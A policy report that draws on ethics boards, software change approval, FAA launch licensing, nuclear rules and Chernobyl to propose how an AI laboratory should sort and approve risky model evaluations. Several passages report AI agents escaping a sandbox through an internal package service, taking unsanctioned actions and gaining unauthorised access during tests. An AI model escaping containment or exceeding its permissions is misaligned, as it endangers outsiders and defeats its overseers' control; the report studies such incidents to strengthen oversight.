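*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* compares central and local approval for a study of traumatic brain injury. The median approval time was 138 days at the 48 centres that needed central approval and 50 days at ten centres that needed only local approval. The central boards worked under different national rules, so the comparison doesn't show that centralising a given country's reviews would slow them down.

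The central arrangements also differed. At 16 centres, one decision covered the whole country and no local board had to review the study again; the median was 98 days. At 17 others, the central decision covered only the centres attached to the board that made it, and the rest also needed an extensive local review; the median was 189 days. A central decision probably saves more time when local boards have to accept it, though even the 98-day median was nearly twice the local median.

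Adding committees within a single institution has a clearer effect. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* compared seven American sites before and after they introduced a new process for scientific review. The median time for ethics review rose from 24 days to 30. About 40% of studies were approved within 22 days in both periods, so the slowdown was among the slower studies. As in any before-and-after comparison, other changes at the sites could account for some of the increase.

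Approval also took longer at the University of California campuses where more trials needed extra reviews. At three campuses, 15% of trials needed three or more extra reviews, such as reviews of biological safety or of who would pay for the patients' care, and the median approval time was 58 days. At the other two, half of the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. Caligiuri and colleagues attribute the difference to campuses interpreting policy differently, since it also appeared among similar trials. An AI laboratory could create the same problem if its security, legal and safety staff each had to approve a test, especially if they did so one after another.

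### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies require a manager or change advisory board from outside the team to approve a software change before it goes live. DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software, has compared teams that need this approval with teams that don't. It measures speed by lead time, roughly how long a finished change takes to reach users, and safety by change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a fault serious enough to need a fix.

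DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that external approval was associated with slower delivery in the 2019 survey. It found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. The book *Accelerate* draws on earlier surveys by some of the same researchers. In a passage reproduced by Vinta Software, it reports that teams with external approval had longer lead times, released less often and took longer to recover from faults, but had similar failure rates. It concludes that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

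DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches. A large batch contains more that can go wrong, and the cause of a failure is harder to find. DORA says its 2019 survey data supported this account, including the link to more failures. *Accelerate* also linked outside approval to slower delivery, but found no link to failures.

These correlations between survey answers could arise even if approval boards caused no delay or failure. Old, fragile software may both slow an organisation down and lead it to set up a board. DORA notes that organisations often respond to outages by adding approvals, in which case the failures came before the board. The same respondent also answers the questions about approval and results, so someone frustrated with the company may rate both poorly.

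The same problem affects the finding that outside approval prevents no failures. If companies use boards mainly for their riskiest systems, then without review those systems should fail more often than others, so an equal failure rate could mean that the boards prevent some failures. A company could test this by choosing at random which of its comparable changes go to a board, then comparing delays and failures between the two groups.

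Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a finding that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. But DORA grades performance partly by speed, so a board that delays every change by a week lowers its organisation's grade through the delay alone. The figure is therefore not separate evidence that boards fail to prevent harm.

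The surveys are better evidence of the delay an approval step causes than of its benefit for AI evaluations. Teams can usually reverse a faulty software change, but they couldn't undo an attack on an outsider during an evaluation. A board's whole value might also lie in preventing one disaster in ten thousand changes, which would hardly alter the average failure rate. DORA recommends that a colleague check each change, that automatic tests run on all of them, and that high-risk changes get extra scrutiny. It also found that teams did better when they understood how to get a change approved, so explaining the process clearly may help even before anyone redesigns it.

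### Launch licences and the 180-day limit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and re-entries in the United States. Since 2021 it has been moving operators to a single set of rules, Part 450, which sets the level of safety they must reach and gives them more choice in how to demonstrate it. The law gives the FAA 180 days to review an application. Accounts differ on whether the FAA meets that limit.

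At a congressional hearing in 2024, the FAA said that it finished 98% of accepted applications within 180 days and took 151 days on average to issue a new licence, according to Space Foundation's *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee Hearing*. Ex Terra JSC's *Industry Critical of the FAA for Space Launch Licensing Delays* reports that David Cavossa, president of an industry association, told the hearing that every Part 450 licence had significantly exceeded the 180-day limit, some by years.

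Both can be right, because the FAA counts from the day it accepts an application. The agency and the company first consult on what the application must contain, and Cavossa included this time in his figure. He called it an endless back-and-forth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). FAA officials replied that the delays came from incomplete or unusually difficult applications, and that the first four Part 450 licences were for new vehicles and needed substantial rework. The 98% must also cover much more than Part 450 licences. The agency reported one late case, which would be 2% of about 50 decisions, and it had issued only six Part 450 licences by then.

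Similar disagreements arise over single launches. When SpaceX was waiting to fly its Starship rocket for the fifth time, it blamed the delay on environmental analysis it considered unnecessary. The FAA said the company had submitted information about a modified flight late, according to AVweb's *FAA Under Fire For Space Launch Licensing Delays*. A record of when each side was waiting for the other would have narrowed the dispute, though they might still have disagreed about whether the analysis was necessary.

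Most of the FAA's licensing requests are for changes to licences it has already issued. Over five years it received 17 new applications and 179 modification requests, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). Six modifications to one licence took 10,747 staff hours in a year (about 1,800 each), roughly the working time of five full-time employees. Thirteen modifications to another took 6,846 hours (about 530 each). Because the hours per modification vary this much, a forecast based only on the number of requests could be badly wrong. Amendments to approved campaigns could burden an AI laboratory's reviewers in the same way.

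The FAA's space office can't expand its review capacity quickly. According to Flying's *Watchdog*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the office struggled to fill specialist posts and needed up to two years to train new staff. One applicant can also take up much of the existing capacity. An FAA official told SpaceNews that SpaceX accounted for 80% of the hundreds of overtime hours his office recorded each month.

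Part 450 already includes two ways to reduce delay. An operator can submit parts of an application early, if the FAA agrees to the plan, and one licence can cover many launches and several sites. The FAA's proposals of October 2026 would go further by having applicants describe some of their methods once for the whole flight safety analysis instead of repeating the description for each part. The agency expects considerable savings but says it lacks the data to estimate them in dollars. It announced three more proposals in November and plans a wider overhaul in 2027, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026).

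Another proposal, from July, would let the FAA waive requirements under 13 statutes, most of them environmental, according to Holland & Knight's *Cleared For Launch* (2026). If it takes effect, licences may well arrive sooner, but partly because the agency is checking less, so shorter waits would be poor evidence that the review had become more efficient. In February 2025, the House Science Committee asked the GAO to examine how effectively and efficiently the FAA was applying Part 450. An audit that measured the whole period from first contact to licence would be more informative than the figures either side has given.

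### Review and repair at Anthropic and OpenAI

Before Anthropic froze its training environments in April 2026, an automated system checked them before and during each run, and a person had to judge every environment it flagged. An overload led to the freeze. In the simple queue model, an overload makes submissions wait, but at Anthropic some flawed environments stayed in training, partly because reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about them. A laboratory that tracks only waiting times could miss such an overload.

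Besides the overload, another reason for the freeze was that Anthropic had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the month it spent re-certifying the repaired environments, but most of the work it describes is engineering.

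OpenAI's restart after the July breakout also involved both decisions and repairs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then examined workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others first needed changes. Security requirements became stricter during this review. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter requirements. Some work that would have passed in July may therefore have needed further repairs in August.

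The two companies' accounts make it possible to separate the causes roughly:

| Work on hold | What it was waiting for | Type of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's changes to training environments, about a month from April | New software, repairs and certification | Mostly engineering, with some review |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, several weeks | An automatic monitor | Engineering |
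| Some of those environments, still paused on August 31 | Manual review | Review |
| Others among them, still paused on August 31 | An improved monitor | Engineering |
| OpenAI's research workloads, from July | A decision on each one | Review |
| Many OpenAI workloads, still paused on August 18 | A move to more secure systems | Engineering |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models due for release, two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Engineering |

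Extra reviewers could have shortened the waits for manual review and individual decisions, but would have done little to shorten the other waits. OpenAI attributes great cost and delay to the engineering needed to meet its new standards. Neither company has published how many workloads were in each group or how long each one waited, and both have an interest in presenting a pause as careful engineering. The table can therefore show which kinds of delay occurred, but not how much time each kind added.

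OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which shortened the wait for the research it most wanted to protect but lengthened it for every other workload. A laboratory with fixed engineering capacity faces the same choice. An approval deadline won't speed up a test that still has nowhere safe to run.

### Where the records agree and disagree

In all four fields, the official review time can be much shorter than the time a team loses. The FAA does not count the time spent on consultation before an application, and an ethics board that counted only its own working days would leave out the time applicants take to reply. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake by counting the days to a decision but not the weeks of repairs that the decision requires. It should record when the evaluators first asked for approval, when each side was waiting for the other, and when the test began.

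The cases differ on whether more staff would help. Workload mattered at the University of California, and a shortage of trained specialists is a plausible cause of delay at the FAA. In Mozambique the applicants took most of the time, and at the AI companies much of the paused work was waiting for engineers. All of these situations produce a long backlog, so a laboratory can't tell from the backlog's length which one it is in.

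There is also little agreement on what benefit the delay brings. The studies of ethics boards measured how long review took but not how much harm it prevented, and DORA found no sign that outside approval made software changes safer. The most direct evidence of a benefit comes from Anthropic, which found faulty environments during its freeze. But Anthropic spent that month testing and rebuilding, so the result supports thorough inspection more than it supports requiring approval before each run.

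## Deciding which tests need individual approval

Institutions that handle nuclear fuel, dangerous microbes or experimental aircraft sort tests by hazard, let the low-risk ones go ahead under general rules, and review the rest individually. This shortens the queue for individual review. In the worked example, nine submissions a week wait 0.9 weeks on average. If sorting removes three of them and all reviews take equally long, the other six wait only 0.15 weeks. But the three removed will probably be the easiest to review. If each would have taken half the average time, the other six take longer on average, and the mean wait falls only to about 0.4 weeks.

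If someone classifies a hazardous test as routine, nobody will review it, so the rule for classifying tests needs as much care as the review itself.

### What a US nuclear plant may decide alone

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants. Every plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and analyses possible accidents. An operator who wants to do something the report doesn't cover may need a licence amendment from the NRC. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), sets out when the operator can proceed without one.

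The operator first checks whether a more specific regulation governs the activity, in which case that regulation applies instead of 50.59. If none does, the operator screens the activity. For a change to the plant, this means asking whether it would adversely affect a design function, which is a job that the safety analysis relies on equipment to do. A test needs further examination if it would use or control equipment outside the bounds of the plant's design, or in a way that conflicts with the report's analyses. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote the standard guide to this process, which the NRC has endorsed. While drafting it, NEI argued that proposals with no bearing on the safety analysis could never meet the criteria for NRC approval, so operators shouldn't spend effort evaluating and reporting them.

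Whatever remains after screening goes to a full evaluation. The operator must obtain an amendment before starting if the change or test would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed in the report
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
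- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make possible a type of accident that the report has not analysed
- make possible a malfunction with a result that the report has not analysed
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of calculation on which the safety analysis rests

The operator also needs an amendment if the test would require a change to the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence. If neither condition applies, the operator can run the test without asking the NRC.

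The word "minimal" was added in 1999. The earlier wording required approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident, which on a strict reading included trivial changes. The current rule gives no figure for "minimal", so engineers have to judge which increases qualify. An AI laboratory that borrowed the word would have to give its evaluators examples of what counts as minimal.

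The operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change or test needed no amendment. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change or test and a summary of its evaluation. It keeps records of tests and procedural changes for five years, and records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. The NRC can use these documents to check the operator's judgement, but sometimes only long after the test.

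One weakness of this arrangement is that the operator decides whether its own proposal needs outside approval. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California relied on 50.59 when it installed steam generators that soon failed. Another weakness is that small increases can add up. Under the rule, the operator judges each change against a report that already includes earlier changes, so several steps could each count as minimal even though their total would not.

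The rule may change soon. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor regulations, including Part 50, which contains 50.59. Anyone who copies the criteria should check the current wording.

### Approving a class of experiments once

Research reactors often run the same kind of experiment many times a year. ANSI/ANS-15.1, the American standard for these reactors' technical specifications, lets a facility approve a class of experiments once. NUREG-1537, the NRC's guidance on licensing these reactors, draws on the same standard. A review committee examines each new experiment or class of experiments, and the head of the facility approves it in writing before it starts. Staff can then repeat it under the approved procedure. Substantive changes go back to the committee, but the manager who runs the reactor day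 to day can approve minor ones.

A university might, for example, approve the irradiation of small samples to find out which elements they contain. The approval would limit the samples' size, contents and effect on the reactor's chain reaction. A geologist's rock or an archaeologist's pottery that met these limits would not need a new committee decision. Some limits apply to every class of experiment, such as the rule at many facilities against irradiating more than 25 milligrams of explosive.

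AI evaluators also repeat one kind of test many times, so class approval suits them. But the reactor stays much the same from one experiment to the next, while evaluators rerun a test because the model has changed. A class of AI tests therefore has to limit which models it covers, as well as which tasks and tools.

### Grading a test as if its precautions had failed

In Britain, Condition 22 of every nuclear site licence covers modifications and experiments on existing plant. *LC22*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for its inspectors, defines an experiment as any test or non-routine activity other than commissioning and scheduled maintenance, which have their own conditions. The site operator must write its own arrangements for classifying experiments by their safety significance, and must document why each experiment is safe. ONR can insist on approving those arrangements,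 and the operator then can't change them without ONR's agreement. This lets ONR control how experiments are classified without reading every proposal.

The guide describes four categories of proposal. Category 1 proposals could substantially increase radiological risk if badly conceived or carried out, for example by giving people outside the site a dose above 5 millisieverts. These usually need ONR's approval in advance. Category 2 covers serious hazards within the site, and the operator informs ONR. Category 3 proposals could cause only minor harm inside a building, and ONR would not normally consider them. Category 4 proposals could not affect nuclear safety even if badly done.

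The operator should assign an experiment's category based on its "unmitigated consequence", meaning what would happen if no safety system worked and nobody intervened. A reliable safety system may justify going ahead with a dangerous experiment, but it doesn't usually move the experiment to a lower category. ONR allows a limited exception at existing facilities, where the operator may give some weight to a proven safety system when assigning the category if the experiment clearly doesn't affect that system.

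Inspectors also check that operators have not divided a high-category proposal into smaller parts to get a lower category. Where appropriate, the operator's arrangements must divide an experiment into stages, and ONR can forbid the operator to begin a stage without its consent. ONR can also order the operator to halt, and the operator may then resume only with ONR's formal consent.

The US Air Force grades flight tests as low, medium or high risk, and the grade determines how senior the approving officer must be. Generally, a group commander can approve low-risk tests, a wing commander medium-risk ones, and the test centre's commander high-risk ones, though local instructions set the exact posts. Flight testers grade the risk that remains after their planned precautions, whereas ONR's method mostly ignores precautions.

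The difference matters for AI tests because evaluators can be wrong about their precautions. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, everyone believed that the environments had no internet access. Graders who counted this supposed isolation as a precaution would have graded the tests low, and the tests could have gone to a junior approver or to none. Graders using the British approach would have assumed that the isolation might fail and graded the same tests near the top.

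### Approval, notice and exemption in genetic research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets safety rules for genetic engineering at institutions that it funds for such work. The 2024 edition of the NIH Guidelines requires researchers to get approval before they start the more hazardous experiments. A local biosafety committee decides on most of these, but a few, such as making an especially deadly toxin in microbes, also need the NIH's approval.

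For experiments in a lower tier, the researcher notifies the committee by the day work begins. The committee still reviews the experiment, but the researcher doesn't have to wait for the review to start work. Many experiments that pose no significant risk are exempt from the Guidelines.

The notice tier suits low-hazard AI tests, because reviewers can see what is being run without delaying anyone. It works badly where harm could happen within the first hour, because an agent could attack an outside system on Monday and the committee might not read the notice until Thursday.

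An institution also needs evidence that a class of activity is safe enough to exempt. In April 2026, after years of reviewing its past actions, the NRC widened the list of routine decisions that need no individual environmental assessment, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. An AI laboratory could use its own test records in the same way, but it would have to be careful with old ones. AISI, for example, had relied on a judgement about internet access that it made for weaker models.

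| Setting | Who decides | Criterion | What happens in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors (50.59) | The operator, or the NRC if a test meets any of eight criteria | Whether the test goes beyond the existing safety analysis | The operator must have a written basis for not asking the NRC |
| US research reactors | A committee and the facility's head for a new class, staff for repeats | Whether the experiment fits an approved class | An experiment that fits no class counts as new |
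| UK nuclear sites (Condition 22) | The operator, usually with ONR's approval for the top category | The consequence if precautions failed | The operator assumes that safety systems don't work, and ONR can halt the test |
| Genetic research (NIH) | A local committee, joined by the NIH for a few experiments | The organism, the gene and the scale of the work | An experiment on no list can start on notice, at the lowest containment level |
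| Air Force flight tests | An officer whose seniority rises with the risk | The risk that remains after precautions | A safety board settles the grade before anyone approves |

The NIH's treatment of unlisted experiments is the most permissive, which is reasonable in a field where decades of work have shown which experiments are dangerous. AI evaluators have much less experience, and a list of hazardous tests from early 2026 might well have left out agents that pass messages to each other through a package service. The research-reactor rule, under which anything unfamiliar counts as new, is safer for AI evaluators.

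### The Chernobyl turbine test

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of one of its turbine generators. If a plant loses outside power, its cooling pumps need electricity until the diesel generators start. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could supply that electricity as it slowed down after they cut off its steam. Staff had run similar tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985.

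The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has given two accounts of the approval for the Chernobyl test. The first, IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986), relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna. It found that the planners had regarded the test as purely electrical and left it to electrical specialists, who paid little attention to nuclear safety. It also found that the staff went ahead without formal approval from the station's safety group, and that "proper authorizations were not obtained".

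The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, includes a report by a Soviet commission. The commission thought the test should not have been treated as purely electrical, because it changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with the protection system. It believed the reactor's designers, its scientific manager and the regulator should all have approved such a test. But the regulations at the time didn't require the plant's managers to ask any of them.

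The two accounts are compatible, because INSAG-1 describes a missing approval inside the plant and the commission describes outside approvals that no rule required. INSAG-7 corrects INSAG-1 on other points. For example, no rule forbade running the reactor for long at low power, and the chief engineer had authorised staff to disconnect the emergency cooling system. The rules let the plant handle a dangerous test internally, so it is misleading to say simply that the operators evaded a required safety review.

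A proper classification of the test might have prevented the accident. Inserting the reactor's control rods to shut it down could briefly increase the power instead, a flaw engineers had discovered at another plant in 1983. The chief design engineer knew about the flaw and had told other plants. He was one of the people whose approval the commission thought necessary, so a review could have applied his knowledge to the test. But he had made no design changes, and many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, so a reviewer who shared that belief would have approved the plan.

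Approving the written plan would also not have covered the changes staff made during the test. The plan specified a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts. The grid controller asked for a delay, and the plant ran at half power for many hours with its emergency cooling disconnected. When staff reduced power again, it fell to 30 megawatts, and they could only raise it to 200. They changed the test to suit these conditions and continued. The IAEA criticises this decision more severely than any other by the operators. It recommends that staff stop a test that can't follow its plan and evaluate any change through a procedure agreed in advance.

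The commission found nothing wrong with the test programme itself and blamed its developers' ignorance of how the reactor would behave. Another IAEA summary, however, lists an insufficiently examined test programme among the main causes, along with severe flaws in the reactor's design. Either way, because the test was labelled "electrical", it went to people who couldn't see its main danger. The same could happen if a laboratory sorted AI evaluations by subject. An agent that can run code and install software may be as hazardous in a coding test as in a cyber test, even though a coding test sounds harmless.

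### Five properties of an AI evaluation

A laboratory can sort AI evaluations more reliably by what the model can reach and do. Most of the hazard comes from five properties: network access, the model's capability, reduced safeguards, tools, and novelty. One of these properties alone is often tolerable, but the incidents of 2026 involved several at once.

The first thing to check is whether a test needs network access, because an isolated model has no direct way to harm outsiders. Anthropic's default for cyber evaluations is a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox connects only to the service the evaluator uses to call the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Some tests need the internet, and Anthropic considers these case by case with the outside evaluator when the model is unreleased. They must determine whether they can reliably detect and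 halt a run if the model acts outside its declared scope. This condition is stricter than showing that the internet is useful for the test, and an evaluator who can detect a violation only in the next day's logs would not meet it.

Indirect connections should count as network access too. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through an internal service for installing software, so a sandbox with such a service is not sealed. The form should list every system the model can send data to, including those that forward requests elsewhere.

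A connection matters more when the model is more capable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two arguments for safety. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument is that it could, but existing safeguards would prevent it. For a weak model, an inability argument may be enough to justify a light check. That argument no longer works in cyber tests of the strongest models, because such models have found unknown software flaws and broken into real systems.

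The decision depends on what the model can do, which is often what the test is meant to find out. Until results show otherwise, the laboratory can treat a new model as at least as capable as the strongest one it has already tested. It can also run the sealed tests first and use their results when deciding on tests that need a connection.

Reducing a model's safeguards makes it more dangerous in the same environment. A released model tested with its ordinary filters on behaves roughly as it already does for customers. Anthropic's rules for testers reflect this, since they don't apply to customers who use models with safeguards in place. With the filters off, a test exposes outsiders to behaviour that no customer could normally obtain, so public use provides little evidence about it.

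Tools matter because they let a model take actions as well as give answers. Running code, sending messages, using passwords, spending money and directing other agents should each count separately in deciding whether a test needs individual approval. A sandbox that is secure against one agent can be much less secure against a thousand that share what they find.

An evaluation is novel if it involves anything the laboratory has not examined before, including a new combination of familiar parts, such as AISI's usual internet access with a stronger model. Under a criterion borrowed from 50.59, an earlier approval doesn't cover an evaluation that could produce a different type of accident from those already analysed.

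Rules about combinations of the five properties would work better than adding up points for each. Harm usually requires both a capable model and a route to outside systems, so a low score on one can make a high score on the other nearly irrelevant. A points system could rank a harmless question-and-answer test of a very new, very capable model as riskier than a cyber test with a small hole in its sandbox. The most important rule would be that any test with reduced safeguards and a route to outside systems needs individual review, whatever its other properties.

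The laboratory also has to decide how far to rely on the sandbox when it grades a test. If it grades every test as though the sandbox had failed, nearly every cyber test of a strong model lands in the top category, and the approval queue becomes unmanageable. ONR's limited exception offers a compromise. A laboratory could count the sandbox as a safeguard if it has withstood recent break-out attempts by a model at least as strong as the one being tested, and if the new test leaves the sandbox's network rules and tools unchanged. It should still rely on the sandbox only in part, because OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox from which its agents escaped. A person or program should therefore also watch any sealed test with the filters off, and be able to stop the run.

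### Sorting five evaluations

Under these rules, a test can be exempt from prior approval but recorded for later inspection, start under a standing protocol, or go to individual review. A standing protocol is a procedure that reviewers have approved once for all tests within stated limits. The five examples below are illustrative.

| Evaluation | Network and tools | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
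| Multiple-choice biology questions for an unreleased model | None | Reduced | Exempt, with a record |
| A familiar set of programming tasks, run on a new version | Sealed sandbox, can run code | Normal | Standing protocol |
| Web research by a model already on public release | Live internet, can read pages but not log in or post | Normal | Standing protocol |
| A familiar set of capture-the-flag challenges | Sealed sandbox, can run code and attack tools | Reduced | Standing protocol if its limits cover the model, otherwise individual review |
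| An attack on a simulated company network | Live internet, can run code and attack tools | Reduced | Individual review |

The biology test is exempt, even though its subject is alarming and the filters are off, because the model can only choose an answer. If the evaluators asked for long written answers instead, the results might include dangerous instructions. That would be a reason to store them securely, which the laboratory's information-security rules can cover without delaying the test.

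Tests that use internet access don't always need individual review. The web-research test doesn't need it because customers already use the same model with the same access. It would need individual review if the evaluators gave the model a password or replaced it with an unreleased model.

The capture-the-flag test is the hardest to classify because it can move from a standing protocol to individual review even when its tasks haven't changed. This happens when the developer has trained a much stronger model. Before the first campaign with that model, reviewers should check whether the sandbox can still contain it. If all goes well, they can extend the protocol so that later campaigns don't have to wait.

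OpenAI's July tests might have looked like the capture-the-flag example to a busy approver, because the agents had no direct internet access. The package service would have put the tests in the same category as the simulated company network. A sorting form whose only question was whether the sandbox had internet access would have misclassified them, even if the evaluator had answered honestly.

An evaluator filling in the form under a deadline has a reason to choose the quicker route. The laboratory could automatically check the network settings and tool list in the test's configuration, so that the decision doesn't depend on the evaluator's own description. It could also follow 50.59 and require a short written reason whenever a test avoids individual review, then have reviewers inspect a sample. If the evaluator can't tell which rule applies, the test should go to individual review, since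 a few unnecessary reviews do less harm than one hazardous test on the quicker route.

### When a review is worth its delay

Behind any sorting rule lies a comparison of costs. Individual review is worth its delay when

$$p \times H > C$$

Here H is the harm that the test might do, p is the chance that the review averts it, and C is the cost of waiting, including the reviewers' time. The chance p has two parts:

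$$p = q \times d$$

Here q is the chance that the test would do harm without a review, and d is the share of those cases that the review would prevent. A dangerous test can still have a low p if the reviewers are unlikely to notice the problem. Other safeguards also lower p. If an automatic check already finds open connections, a human reviewer who finds them again adds nothing to p.

Suppose a campaign has 200 runs, reviewing it costs $50,000 in delay and staff time, and a review would prevent half of all incidents. These figures are invented, but the records from 2026 give two very different values for q, the risk of an incident. In Anthropic's search, six of 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access. If each run carried that risk independently, a campaign of 200 would have about a 0.85% chance of at least one incident. The review would then avert an incident about 0.43% of the time, so it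 would be worth its cost only if an incident did more than about $12 million of harm.

In AISI's exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. At that rate, at least one incident in 200 runs is almost certain. The review would prevent an incident about half the time and would pay for itself if an incident did more than about $100,000 of harm.

The two rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, mostly because AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, while Anthropic counted every run in which access was possible, and because the models and tasks differed. Both rates come from real records, so people can cite AISI's to argue for more review or Anthropic's to argue for faster testing. The best estimate for a new campaign should come from tests with similar access and a similar model, but there may be very few of those.

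The value of d is even less certain, and nobody has published a figure for AI evaluations. Someone reading the plans in 2026 could have seen some of the faults, such as prompts that set no boundaries, but not the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service. Both people who trust reviewers and sceptics can therefore cite incidents that support their view.

Estimates of H depend on whether they count only the harm that occurred or also the harm that could have occurred. AISI found no harm from its exercise, so counting only actual harm gives a low estimate. A more cautious estimate would include the damage that an agent's malicious code could have done if the software project's maintainer had accepted it. Chernobyl's earlier turbine tests had also done no harm, so averaging their results would not have shown how much harm the next test could do.

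The two sides also count C differently. A developer bears the cost of a late release directly, while much of the harm from an escaped agent falls on outsiders who had no say in the test. If employees are already using the model, C must include any danger that the test would have revealed sooner. People who want AI development to slow down may regard a later release as a benefit and subtract it from C, so they could disagree with the developer about the result even if they agree on every probability.

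Nuclear regulation has a similar dispute. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to let applicants for reactor licences reuse test data from Defense and Energy Department projects. Supporters called the traditional process slow and expensive, while opponents feared that the new rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC said it would still review each application independently. Whether that resolves the dispute depends on how much an independent review adds, which is the same uncertain quantity as d.

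A laboratory can sort its tests without resolving all this by running the calculation with each side's figures and seeing whether the answer changes. For multiple-choice questions without tools, q is so close to zero that review is hardly ever worth a delay. For an attack exercise with live internet and the filters off, even a moderate estimate of harm justifies a delay. The answer is most likely to change for the sealed cyber test of a strong model.

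Approving a class of tests once can make that disagreement less important. If one $50,000 review covers 20 similar campaigns, the cost per campaign falls to $2,500. Even at Anthropic's low incident rate, the review pays for itself if an incident would do about $600,000 of harm, instead of $12 million. This assumes that reviewing the class prevents as large a share of incidents as reviewing each campaign would, which is plausible only if the later campaigns resemble the one the reviewers examined.

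## Writing a standing protocol for repeated tests

When evaluators run nearly the same test every week, a standing protocol saves reviewers from examining it each time. Because no one questions the evaluator before each run, the protocol must include answers to the questions a reviewer would have asked. Hospitals, animal laboratories and IT departments already use such approvals, and medical researchers have recorded in some detail what still went wrong.

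### What the document must contain

A standing protocol is based on a hazard analysis, in which the reviewers write down what the test could do to outsiders, which precautions should prevent that, and what they have assumed. For a sealed cyber test, the main assumption is that the model can't escape the sandbox, and the evidence comes from escape attempts by particular models. If an evaluator later uses a stronger model, that evidence no longer supports the approval, even if everything else about the test is the same. The evaluator may not realise this if the reviewers never wrote the assumption down.

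Each assumption should lead to at least one approved limit that somebody can check. "The environment is suitably isolated" is a poor limit because two honest people could disagree about whether a sandbox meets it. "Every outbound connection fails except the one to the model's own service" is better because a script can test the connections. Some limits need human judgement, such as whether a fictional company's name also belongs to a real one. For those, a second person who did not design the test should answer yes or no. If neither a script nor a second person can check a condition, tests that depend on it should go to individual review.

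The protocol should also say who may declare that a test falls under it. These people need to know its limits well, and they should put their name and the date on each declaration. Another named person should own the protocol, keep it accurate and have the power to suspend it. At AISI, an owner would have been responsible for revisiting the outdated judgement about internet access.

An expiry date forces a new review even if nobody has noticed a change. AI models can change a great deal before any reasonable expiry date, so the protocol also needs a list of events that end the approval immediately. It should also list the minor changes that don't need review. Otherwise, evaluators must either send every corrected spelling mistake to the reviewers or decide for themselves what counts as minor.

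### Medical studies approved before an outbreak

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, British funders paid for urgent research, but some studies finished too late to have much effect on patients' care. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the time it took to call for proposals, fund them, set up the studies and obtain approvals. In another country, a 2009 trial of steroids for critically ill patients began two to three weeks after the pandemic's peak and recruited only 26 of the 438 people it needed.

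In 2012 the UK's National Institute for Health Research funded nine studies for the next pandemic. The researchers obtained permissions, arranged how to collect data and ran pilots where they could. They then "hibernated" the studies, keeping them on standby until a pandemic arrived.

One of the nine was the British version of the Clinical Characterisation Protocol, a plan for collecting information and samples from patients with a new infection. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed the protocol in 2012 with ISARIC, an international group of research networks, according to *First Witness Statement of Professor Malcolm (Calum) Gracie Semple (OBE)* (Semple, 2023). The WHO's ethics committee approved it in April 2013, according to *Viral Coinfections in Hospitalized Coronavirus Disease 2019 Patients*. An English committee's reference number also dates from 2013, but the Scottish committee's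 dates from 2020, which suggests that Scottish approval was not ready in advance.

Researchers activated the study on January 17, 2020, two weeks before the UK reported its first confirmed COVID-19 patient. *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19* (Docherty, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) gives February 6 as the start of enrolment, while the paper on coinfections gives February 5. By April 19, staff at 208 hospitals had enrolled 20,133 patients, about a third of all COVID-19 admissions in England, Scotland and Wales.

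Semple (2020) explains that the protocol could cover a previously unseen disease because its designers deliberately did not name a pathogen. It accepted patients with a proven or likely infection of "public health interest", and Public Health England then specified the infection. It also did not assume a diagnostic test would exist. Researchers could choose among tiers, from copying routine medical records to taking repeated samples. They needed consent to take research samples.

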